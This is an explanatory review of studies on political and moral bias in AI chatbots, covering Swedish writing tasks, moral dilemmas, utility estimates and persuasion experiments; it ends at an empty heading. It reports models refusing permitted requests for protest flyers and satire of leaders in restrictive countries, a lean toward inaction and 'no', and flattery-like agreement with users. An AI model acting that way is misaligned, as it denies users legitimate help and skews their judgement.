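*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people ask models for a piece of writing instead of an opinion. The researchers took 97 policy proposals from three popular Swedish voting guides, which are websites that match users to parties, and added ten of their own. One of the 107, "How does AI affect society?", is a question rather than a proposal. They combined each with 77 writing tasks, including speeches, letters, policy briefs and social media captions. Each combination had three versions, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. They ran the resulting 24,717 prompts on each of six models, 148,302 runs in all, between 30 July and 12 August, shortly before Sweden's election.

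Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into five categories, from entirely for the proposal to entirely against it, with refusals counted separately. The table shows how many proposals had one category covering at least half of a model's responses to the neutral prompts:

| Model | Entirely for | Mostly for | Neutral | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 2 | 5 | 77 | 23 |
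| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 0 | 43 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 0 | 31 | 55 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 0 | 22 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 0 | 11 | 58 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 0 | 9 | 48 |

No model had a majority against any proposal, which is suspicious because the list includes proposals from both left and right. On average, the five models other than Grok clearly supported both introducing a third legal gender and repealing the law on changing legal gender, which point in opposite political directions. The prompts are the likely reason. In the researchers' example, the "neutral" version asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden *should* adopt the euro, so a model that writes a one-sided essay in favour may just be following the instruction.

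The comparisons between models are more informative, since every model got the same prompts. Bruinsma and colleagues score each text from +2 (entirely for) to −2 (entirely against) and average over the tasks. On a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts entirely for, 1 mostly for, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against, and refused three times. Leaving out the refusals, its position is

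> (2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

while the other five averaged +0.83. On repealing the gender law, Grok scored +1.92 and the others +0.79. It was less favourable than the others to the progressive proposal and more favourable to the conservative one, so a general habit of agreeing can't explain the difference. Grok was also more supportive of making health and school staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22 against −0.03), of banning burqas in public, and of life sentences for teenagers.

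The researchers then measured how far each model was from Sweden's eight parliamentary parties:

> distance = average of |model's position − party's position|

The voting guides code each party's position on a proposal as −2, −1, +1 or +2. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the largest party, though Grok was practically as close to the conservative Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant for any model. A model that wrote perfectly neutral text would score 0 on every proposal, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's positions. It would therefore look closest to whichever party had the mildest positions, regardless of what they were. GPT's distances, which range only from 1.52 to 1.78, are probably weak evidence of its politics.

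Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) therefore makes the chatbots sound more balanced than their individual texts are. A model that supports a left-wing proposal in one text and a right-wing proposal in the next averages out near the middle, but someone who reads only one of those texts sees only one side. The classification is also provisional, because two human coders had not finished checking a sample of 540 texts.

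Researchers in Denmark drew a harsher conclusion from tests they ran in February and March on models including ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Qwen. The University of Copenhagen's news release *Researchers* (2026) calls chatbots biased and warns people not to use them for political advice.

### Why GPT came out both ways

OpenAI's models have now finished near both ends of the scale:

| Test | Task | Judge | Result for GPT | What the test can show |
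|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization Research Lab | Answer 30 political questions | US readers | Most slanted | Whether readers notice a lean |
| Anthropic | Help both sides of a dispute | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fifth of six | Whether each side gets equal help |
| The Post, in The Decoder | Answer in 30 words | The newspaper | Most one-sided of six | Which argument a model picks when space is short |
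| Bruinsma and colleagues | Write about a proposal | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Most neutral of six | Whether a model adds the other side unasked |

Differences in answer length and instructions explain much of the disagreement between tests. Removing the Post's instructions cut GPT-5.5's left-only answers from 80% to 34%, with the country, language and model unchanged. Removing the fringe questions brought the figure down to 15.8%. The Swedish researchers allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left plenty of room to present a second side.

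The tasks also gave the models different choices. The Post asked a question and the model picked a side. The Swedish prompts named the proposal, and often the side, so the model mainly chose whether to raise objections. GPT usually did, and Grok usually didn't. It is therefore consistent for a model to readily add a counterargument to a long essay but put the left's argument first when it has only one sentence.

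The Swedish test also had a looser standard for neutrality, counting a text as neutral if it was roughly balanced between supporting and opposing a proposal. Many of GPT-5.5's longer English answers would probably have met that standard, yet the stricter scoring put two thirds of them left of centre. The 77 neutral results in Sweden are therefore good evidence that GPT covers both sides, but they only weakly suggest that it treats them equally.

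Country affects how a model's political position is labelled more than how the model behaves. In the Post's test, GPT-5.5 backed a single-payer healthcare system, which is a left-wing position in the United States. The closest Swedish proposal is for central government to take control of healthcare, which is a different dispute with different sides. Bruinsma and colleagues note that IssueBench, an American study with a similar design, found all the models it tested closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that the models look more centrist in Sweden because Swedish politics is further left.

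The choice of judge seems to matter least for the Post's results, because a model that rescored the newspaper's 180 answers agreed with 178 of its labels, though those labels were simple. Hall, Westwood and Grimmer found that models are poor at predicting whether a person would see another model's answer as biased, so the human check on the Swedish results is necessary.

Different versions of GPT may also explain some of the gap. The Post tested GPT-5.5, and the Swedish researchers used a version labelled "chat latest" from May 2026. But both tests included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. DeepSeek was among the more one-sided models in each. Grok gave left-only answers to 40% of the Post's questions but was the most conservative model in the Swedish test, at least on migration, crime and gender.

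Two results are consistent despite most of these differences. Gemini ranked first for evenness with American readers, in Anthropic's test and in the Post's, and second in Sweden, across several versions of the model. Grok differs from the other models on particular subjects. In the Post's test it took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, in line with Elon Musk's public views, and the Swedish texts show the same lean on gender. The Decoder suspects, plausibly but without proof, that somebody at xAI adjusted Grok on certain topics, since its answers elsewhere often leaned left.

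Anthropic's test and the Swedish one both stop after a single reply, while real conversations continue and the model may draw on what the user said before. Bruinsma, quoted by Chalmers University of Technology, says such conversations are the next thing to study.

### The developer's country and the user's language

American and Swedish parties are a narrow basis for comparing models from several parts of the world. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, describes a study by Maarten Buyl and colleagues that used people instead of policies. The researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politicians, activists and thinkers born after 1850, in the six official languages of the United Nations. They then gave each description back to the model that had written it and asked it to rate how positively the description portrayed the person, on a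 five-point scale.

Western models were more favourable to people associated with human rights and inclusivity, while Chinese models were more favourable to people associated with state stability and economic control, and more critical of Chinese dissidents. Models from Arabic-speaking countries tended to favour advocates of free markets. Models from the same country also differed. Gemini favoured progressive values and environmentalism, while Grok leaned towards conservative nationalism. Alibaba's Qwen was more international in outlook than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan.

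Describing a person is a realistic task that doesn't force the model to choose between options. But each model rated its own text, so the test would miss part of a model's tilt if the model rated its own loaded phrases as neutral. Gemini's result is also hard to reconcile with its high scores for balance elsewhere. A model may present both sides of a policy when asked about it, yet still describe a climate activist more warmly than an oil minister.

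Results for Qwen also conflict. It was the only Chinese model in Bladon and Bent's comparison that clearly favoured China, but here it looks like the more cosmopolitan of two models. The two teams tested different versions on different tasks, and neither result justifies treating "Chinese models" as a reliable category. Tijl De Bie, one of Buyl's co-authors, told Dolan that the effects may be fairly small in isolation, and that he is concerned about how many people will use the models.

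The language of the question can matter as much as the choice of model. Buyl and colleagues often got a different leaning from the same model in Chinese than in English. Studies also disagree on whether models argue more readily for a position or against it. In *Clash of Languages*, models were readier to argue for one. The Swedish models were readier to argue against one when the prompt named a side. They followed instructions to call a proposal a bad idea 97% to 99% of the time, but a good idea only 83% to 93% of the time. They refused outright in just 0.9% of cases, so most of the texts that didn't follow the instruction hedged instead.

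### Criticism of leaders

Models can also treat governments unequally, regardless of left and right. The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions, tested this in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026 it asked ten models from six companies for political criticism of leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

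Two of the seven requests were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). The models refused these 14% of the time when the target was in a permissive place and 34% of the time when it was in a restrictive one. The Oversight Board counted evasions, such as a limerick with nothing critical in it, as refusals. Its automatic classifier matched human reviewers 97% of the time, so classification errors can't explain a gap that large.

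Models sometimes cited local law when they refused. Asked for a flyer against the King of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro said it could not produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws", the laws against insulting a monarch. The request came from Australia, in English, through servers mainly in the United States. Other models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders when asked for a flyer against Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, but wrote one about Donald Trump or King Charles. Models' accounts of their own reasons are unreliable, so these explanations don't establish why they refused.

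When the models gave a yes-or-no opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, so their refusals don't reflect a preference for autocrats. They were also more likely to advise against joining protests in the restrictive places, usually because of the danger. That is reasonable advice for somebody in Phnom Penh. The danger also gives some reason to refuse the flyer request, which said that a protest was taking place, but it is a weaker reason to refuse the limerick request, which mentioned no protest.

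The Oversight Board doesn't claim to know whether training data, safety training or deliberate restrictions are responsible. The ten hand-picked places also differ in more than their speech laws, including in how much English text exists about their politics. The researchers tested the underlying models with the hosting companies' extra content filters switched off, so refusal rates in a consumer app could be higher or lower.

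## Do models also tilt on moral questions?

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to move his mother, who has dementia, into a nursing home against her wishes. No political party has a position on that, so a tester can't send the same request from the other party's side. The question also has more than two sides, since the man might weigh his mother's safety, a promise he once made to her, the strain on his marriage and her right to decide.

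Moral philosophers have built rival theories around considerations like these. Utilitarianism judges an act by its effects on everyone's welfare. Deontology holds that some duties bind even when breaking them would do more good. In virtue ethics, the right act is what a person of good character would do. Care ethics starts from responsibilities to particular people, and contractualism is based on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A model could lean towards any of these five theories over another.

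The usual baselines are less useful here too. Philosophers have no consensus on the nursing home. Surveys show what most people think, but most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and would not push a stranger in front of it to save the five. A model that gave both answers would match public opinion, but a utilitarian would call its answers contradictory. Researchers therefore mostly test whether a model's advice stays the same when the wording changes and the facts don't, and compare the result with people's answers. This detects a model with no settled view, but a model that consistently applied one contested theory would pass.

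### A preference for doing nothing

People tend to judge harm they cause by acting more harshly than equal harm they allow by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested four models for it: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. They gave 13 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing, and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good to the models and to 285 Americans. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule.

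The other nine problems showed a similar pattern. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or carrying on as before. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required no action.

A second experiment, with 474 people, found that most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. For example, a model might answer "no" when someone asks whether to leave an important call to help a roommate in trouble, and "no" again when he asks whether to stay on the call instead of helping, which is the opposite advice. The third experiment used everyday dilemmas from Reddit and 491 people, according to the abstract of *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*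 (2024), an earlier version of the paper. Rewording the question in this way shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by between 9.8 and 33.7.

The fourth experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause of the biases. Only the chat version had both biases. The base model and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, had neither. Maier blames the common practice of training models on people's ratings of their answers, since a rater who sees one answer at a time can't notice that it contradicts another. The base model's result is weak evidence by itself, because base models handle forced choices badly. Centaur had learned to answer such questions, but from human choices, so its resemblance to people is unsurprising. The experiment makes post-training the likely source of the biases in one model family.

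### The injured deer

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for omission bias on a larger scale in *OMIT the Action*. In one of their 218 dilemmas, you have hit a deer with your car and it is suffering. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for your word, and the question is whether you will have her do it. In the second, she is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop her. Lee and colleagues count omission bias only when a model answers no to both questions, which lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second.

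The rate ran from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model also made by Google. Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones from the same family. Llama 3.1's rate, for example, fell from 49% with 8 billion parameters to 11% with 70 billion. Among more recent models, Grok 4.3 scored 12% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18%. These rates are for unusually hard cases, because the researchers had a language model answer as a follower of each of the five theories and kept only dilemmas where followers of at least two theories consistently chose opposite outcomes. On a random selection from the full set, the average for the eight main models was 17%, compared with 30% on the hard cases.

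GPT-4o, one of the four models in Cheung, Maier and Lieder's study, scored only 6%. It was slightly more likely to make the reverse mistake of intervening in both versions. So the size of even a single model's bias depends a good deal on which dilemmas the tester picks.

Lee and colleagues also tried four ways of making the models think first. The averages for the eight models were:

| Instruction | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome both times |
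|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then answer | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Answer, imagine the reversed situation, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Arguing against one's first answer is a standard remedy for bias in people, but here it made the bias worse. Lee and colleagues suspect that the models often started with a cautious no and then produced reasons to keep it. Thinking step by step helped most, but only about half of the improvement came from consistent answers. The rest came from models that now intervened in both versions.

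Some of these models may not be biased. A person who believes that killing is worse than letting die, or that it isn't her place to overrule a friend, could consistently answer no to both questions about the deer. Lee and colleagues say that their measure doesn't make action morally better than inaction. The lean towards the word "no" is harder to defend, because no moral theory makes the right answer depend on how the question is phrased.

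### How much depends on the word "no"?

When a model answers "no" to a moral question, it may be rejecting the proposal, or it may favour the word "no" or the option listed second. Huang (2026) separated these influences in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, which tested ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million questions.

Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it, with "yes" printed first in half the questions and "no" in the other half. The score runs from −1, for a model that always says no, to +1, for one that always says yes. With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when "yes" came first and about −0.49 when "no" did. Half the sum of the two scores gives the pull of the word, and half the difference gives the pull of the position:

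> word = (−0.91 − 0.49) / 2 = −0.70
>
> position = (−0.91 + 0.49) / 2 = −0.21

Most of Claude's apparent disapproval therefore came from a tendency to choose a particular word, and the rest came from a tendency to choose whichever option came last. Part of the planned data for this model is missing, so the exact figures are uncertain. When the model reasoned first, its overall score moved 0.70 closer to zero.

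GPT-5.6 Luna had a different fault. On the ordinary test it scored −0.08, which is close to ideal. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and varied their meaning and order, Luna tended to affirm whatever was proposed, with a pull of +0.42. Presumably something in the yes-or-no format had offset this tendency. A user who asked Luna whether a choice was acceptable, and then whether it was wrong, might get agreement both times. More reasoning reduced the pull to +0.22.

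Huang's last experiment is the most relevant to ordinary use, because the models wrote in their own words what they would do. Two other models then read each answer and recorded the decision. Over 97% of the answers chose one course of action, and the two scoring models agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored. The decisions also matched the models' numerical ratings of each course quite closely, with a typical correlation of 0.87. So these models have fairly stable leanings on moral dilemmas, and requiring a one-word answer hides them. However, all 20 dilemmas are well known, and the models may have seen them in training, which would make their answers look more settled than they would be on a less familiar question like the nursing home one.

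### Pricing lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for values that a model might deny if asked about them directly. They gave models pairs of outcomes and asked which one they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. From thousands of these choices, they estimated how strongly each model valued each outcome, including the survival of people from different countries.

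Here is the method with invented numbers. A model chooses "ten people in Japan are saved" over "ten people in the United States are saved" 84% of the time, averaged over both orders. The method gives each outcome a utility that varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with variance σ², and assumes that

> P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Since Φ(1) is 0.84, the Japanese outcome has an average utility 1 higher, if the two variances add up to 1. The researchers repeat the comparison with different numbers of people, *N*, and fit a curve for each country:

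> U(*N*) = *a* × ln *N* + *b*

Suppose *a* is 0.5 for both countries and *b* is 1 higher for Japan. One Japanese life is then worth as much as *N* American lives when 0.5 × ln *N* = 1, so *N* is about 7.4.

The exchange rate depends heavily on *a*, which measures how strongly the number of people affects the model's choices. If *a* were 2, the same 84% preference would give a rate of only 1.6. An extreme rate can therefore result from a weak effect of numbers as well as from a strong effect of nationality.

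Mazeika and colleagues found that, in GPT-4o's preferences, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, and the model's own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American. They argue that such preferences are more than noise, because those of the largest models formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) less than 1% of the time. The models' free-text answers also fitted their estimated preferences fairly well. When asked questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

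### Do the prices mean anything?

Critics have objected first to the forced choice, which makes even a model with no preference pick a letter. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the main results did not hold up when a model could say it was indifferent.

The question is also ambiguous because it doesn't say that the people in the other option die. A model might therefore treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one. A critic who reran the published code got an exchange rate of about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life with the original wording. Spelling out who would die in each case lowered the rate to 1.7. Mazeika replied that the two wordings describe different situations. But he agreed that the models have no single set of utilities, and said that letting them reason first brings the rates much closer to one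 to one.

Two later papers tested whether these values carry over to other settings. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changes with the context it is working in. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tied tasks to outcomes such as saved lives, to see whether models would do better work for outcomes they seemed to value more. They did not across 8,400 comparisons, even though the outcomes usually differed widely in estimated utility. People don't always work harder for causes they value either, but the result still gives little support to the idea that these values drive models' behaviour.

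Averaging a model's choices may also make it seem to rank moral principles more consistently than it does. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short stories, each about somebody violating a principle such as loyalty, fairness or not causing physical harm, and asked them to pick the worse act. Each model was given 12 sets of stories, which differed in severity and in the order of the options. Only 36 of the 60 sets of choices fitted any single ranking of the principles. Swapping the order of the options changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst offence to the second least serious.

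When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the average rankings for four of the five models were neat and nearly identical, with physical harm the worst and disloyalty the least bad, as most people rank them. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any of the 12 sets. The models had to answer without reasoning, which probably made them less consistent than they would be in a normal chat. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the order of the options, but not over sets of different severity, so their results may have less of this problem.

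The exchange rates are best read as evidence that a model's snap answers treat groups unequally, which is worth correcting. Political Consistency Training reduced this inequality in one model. The exchange rates don't reliably predict the advice a user would get, and they are even less reliable for predicting what a model would do if lives were at stake.

### Ordinary conversations

Few people ask a chatbot to choose between Japanese and American lives, so ordinary conversations matter too. In 2025 Anthropic examined 700,000 of Claude's conversations from a single week and analysed the roughly 308,000 that called for some judgement. Claude most often expressed practical values, such as helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. The moral values it expressed depended on the subject; healthy boundaries, for example, came up in advice about relationships. Claude strongly supported the user's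 own values in about 28% of the conversations and strongly resisted them in 3%, a pattern that resembles flattery more than a fixed tilt. Claude sorted the conversations itself, and the data cover only Anthropic's models.

Most comparisons between different developers' models still use set dilemmas. Huang found that the models largely agreed about which dilemmas justify breaking a rule for the greater good, although Gemini 3 Flash ranked them clearly differently across wordings. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* had models decide whom a driverless car should spare. In most of OpenAI's GPT-4o models, being human rather than a pet raised the chance of being spared by about 90 percentage points, compared with 60 among people. Being young rather than old raised it by only 20 points, compared with 50 among people. OpenAI's o1-mini almost always saved the larger group.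 Models from one company can thus differ from each other about as much as models differ from people.

Advice can also change when a company updates its model. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. Its authors worry that users will absorb this lean and repeat it in text that is used to train later models. There is little evidence for this full loop, but there is some evidence for the first step, in which users absorb the lean from the advice.

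### Advice that contradicts itself

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question in several ways. Some of the answers were arguments for the sacrifice and others were arguments against it, and the researchers kept three of each.

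They then recruited 1,851 Americans and showed each one of the answers and one of the two trolley dilemmas, diverting the trolley or pushing the stranger. They told half the participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and the other half that it came from a moral adviser. The analysis covers the 767 who could afterwards say correctly who had advised them and what the advice was.

In both dilemmas, people who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to approve of it than people who had read one against it. In the dilemma about the stranger on the bridge, the advice reversed the majority's judgement. Knowing that the adviser was a chatbot made almost no difference.

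Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have reached the same judgement without the advice. Many were no doubt right, since the advice may have matched what they already thought. But the two groups' estimates of what they would have decided alone differed nearly as much as their actual judgements. The estimates should have been about the same if people could discount the advice's influence. Participants thought that only 67% of others would have reached the same judgement without the advice.

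The experiment has two weaknesses. Every participant got advice, so it shows that opposite answers lead people to different judgements, but not how far either answer moves them from their original judgement. The researchers also excluded 59% of participants for failing the two questions, a rule they had set in advance. Careless readers were probably influenced less, so the effect on everyone who sees such an answer is likely to be smaller. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found similar results in two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's, but it had little effect on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

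If a chatbot argues for the sacrifice to one user and against it to the next, some people end up with a view they got by chance, but public opinion as a whole moves very little. A chatbot that always argued for the sacrifice would push everybody the same way. Making models more consistent would stop users from getting different advice by chance, but it could also shift public opinion more.

### Should a model have moral views?

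Krügel and colleagues conclude that chatbots are not moral agents and should not give moral advice. They want chatbots to decline any question that requires a moral stance or, ideally, to give the arguments on both sides with a caveat. This approach protects the user's own judgement and suits dilemmas on which thoughtful people disagree. Its weakness, as they admit, is that everyday dilemmas are varied and subtle. A model may easily recognise a trolley problem but miss that a question about care-home fees also involves a promise.

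The opposite view is that a helpful adviser can't avoid moral judgement. To tell the man anything useful about his mother, a model has to decide whether to mention the promise. Refusing also has consequences, since it tends to leave things as they are, which models already seem to favour. Mazeika and colleagues add that if nobody chooses a model's values, it will keep whatever values its training happened to produce. They retrained a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73% to 91%. But language models played the citizens, using census profiles, so the assembly's choices may reflect a model's values.

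Even removing a bias involves a moral choice. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that developers have to decide which human biases a model should keep, because some serve people well. For example, training away omission bias entirely would mean taking the utilitarian side in the old dispute over whether killing is worse than letting die.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to be neutral about slavery, and OpenAI's rules already separate such cases from questions like euthanasia. On questions like euthanasia, the stronger argument is for a model that identifies what is at stake, explains how people with different values would decide, and leaves the decision to the user. This is harder than declining to answer, because the model has to represent each outlook coherently. Wasson and colleagues tested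 something close to this by checking whether a model's choices could come from a mixture of several consistent rankings, as one would expect if it drew on several moral outlooks. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed.

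## Does a tilted answer change its reader's opinion?

ChatGPT's advice in the trolley experiment openly favored one side. Most tilted answers are milder, and someone who reads a fair-sounding summary that omits one side's best point may well keep their original opinion.

Researchers have tested this on people reading a model's text, talking to a chatbot or writing with a model's suggestions. Some experiments relied on the tilt the model already had, while in others the researchers added one, usually through a hidden instruction. Adding a tilt makes cause and effect easier to establish, because researchers can run the same model with and without it, but the added tilt may be much stronger than any in an ordinary product. An unmodified model's tilt is realistic, but no untilted copy of that model exists, so researchers have to compare the model with something else.

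### Reading history

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work. The other was a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Each participant read either GPT-4o's summaries or, for comparison, Wikipedia's. For the default GPT-4o summaries, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the others, they gave it a set of liberal or conservative opinions from survey data and had it write from that viewpoint. All the GPT-4o summaries were factually accurate.

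Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. Shu and colleagues scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal):

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
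| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The effect size *d* measures the difference between the groups' average opinions in standard deviations, and 0.14 is small. Assuming that opinions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

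The default result is also fragile. When Shu and colleagues split the readers by ideology, the default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives. Smaller groups give noisier estimates, so a weak effect can easily lose significance when the sample is split. But a further analysis gave moderate support to there being no effect in any of the three groups. If so, there could be a positive effect overall only if the readers being compared contained different mixes of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Slightly more liberals might, by chance, have been given the GPT-4o summaries. The overall result did pass a correction for multiple tests, so it is some evidence of an effect, but it needs to be replicated.

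The results for the framed summaries are firmer, at least on the liberal side. Liberal framing moved readers of all three ideologies, by between 0.18 and 0.21 points. Conservative framing had a significant effect only on conservatives, who moved by 0.17. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instruction may have conflicted with GPT-4o's own lean, making those texts less effective. The texts may also have been equally good and liberals harder to move, and the experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

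The experiment also had no group that read nothing, so it shows that GPT-4o's readers ended up slightly to the left of Wikipedia's, but not how far either text moved them. Both events they read about were protests by groups that the left tends to sympathise with. GPT-4o's default summaries of similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, tended to have a liberal framing too, but nobody tested those on readers. Daniel Karell, the senior author, says in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* that the effects are "modest but could compound" in people who often ask chatbots for facts.

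### Talking to a model as it comes

A tilt has more chances to change the user's opinion in a conversation, because the model can respond to whatever the user finds unconvincing. The user can also object.

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with 935 registered American voters on the presidential race between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Of these, 695 discussed the candidates' policies over five exchanges with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo, all since replaced. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone, but the models' replies favoured Biden whichever candidate the voter supported.

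Each voter divided 100% between the two candidates before and after. Biden's average share rose from 50.8% to 52.4%. His lead in the sample, the figure people usually quote, rose much more, from 0.7% to 4.6%, because of how the researchers counted votes. They counted anyone above 50% for Biden as a Biden voter, anyone below as a Trump voter, and anyone at exactly 50% as neither, so an undecided voter who moved from 50% to 51% changed the lead as much as one who moved to 100%. About 24% of the initially neutral voters moved to Biden's side. Trump supporters' average share for Biden rose from 8.1% to 10.6%, while Biden supporters' stayed at 93.1%, partly because many were already at 100%.

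The other 240 people wrote down their thoughts about the candidates without a chatbot. Compared with them, voters who talked to a model moved towards Biden by 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on the model. So thinking about the election can't explain the shift. But nobody in the experiment talked to a balanced chatbot, so the cause could be the tilt, the information, or a pleasant conversation with something that seemed well informed. Potter and colleagues say they can't tell which features of the conversations mattered.

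Among neutral voters, a stronger tilt went with a bigger shift. Llama, the most pro-Biden of the three models, moved them to 57.0%, while GPT-4, the least pro-Biden, had no significant effect. Among Trump supporters, however, Llama had the smallest effect. One wrote that the AI's talk "makes me like Biden even less than before I started". A strong tilt may persuade neutral voters but annoy opponents, in which case a mild one could work better on opponents.

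### A larger test finds nothing

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, since updated with 2026 models) directly compared unmodified and instructed models. In its experiment, 1,523 participants each considered a policy proposal on each of gun control, immigration, police and taxes. For each topic, participants were randomly assigned to a three-minute conversation with a model or to no conversation. Some models had given relatively conservative or relatively liberal answers on that topic in earlier tests, and these had either a hidden instruction to argue for their side or only an instruction to stay on topic. Another model was instructed to present both sides. Participants then said whether they supported the proposal.

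The results are odds ratios. If 50 people in 100 support a proposal after one conversation and 60 in 100 after another, the odds are 1 and 1.5, and the odds ratio is 1.5. Here, a ratio above 1 means that people ended up closer to the side of the model they had talked to. For models not instructed to argue, the ratio was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.17), which is very close to no effect. Instructing the models to argue multiplied the ratio by 3.36, a difference of about 10.6 percentage points. The paper's headline figure, an average shift of 3.5 points across all the conversations, comes from the instructed models.

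Neither the relatively liberal models (0.99) nor the relatively conservative ones (0.97) detectably shifted people's opinions compared with those of people who had no conversation or a balanced one. This mostly answers the concern that both sets of models might have pushed people the same way, since nearly all models lean left and a "conservative" model is conservative only relative to the others.

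That seems to contradict Potter and colleagues, but the two results may be compatible. A common conversion from odds ratios to standard deviations is

> *d* ≈ ln(odds ratio) × √3 / π

The confidence interval for the relatively liberal models goes down to 0.82, equivalent to a leftward shift of about 0.11 standard deviations. In the Biden experiment, most voters were near one end of the scale or the other, so the standard deviation was probably around 40 points, which would make a 2-point shift only about 0.05 standard deviations. Aldahoul and colleagues could easily have missed an effect that small, because they recorded a single yes or no per topic, while Potter and colleagues measured each person twice on a 100-point scale.

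There may also have been little tilt to detect. The researchers had classified the models by asking them to vote as if they were American voters, and a model that votes like a strong Democrat can still give a balanced explanation in a chat. Conversations with uninstructed models ended on the side of the model's measured position only half the time. In a separate test in the same paper, three judge models rated 64% to 81% of each model's answers to real users' political questions as neutral. The null result is good evidence that a short chat with a current model rarely changes anyone's mind about gun control, but weaker evidence about the effect of a lopsided answer.

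### Talking to a partisan model

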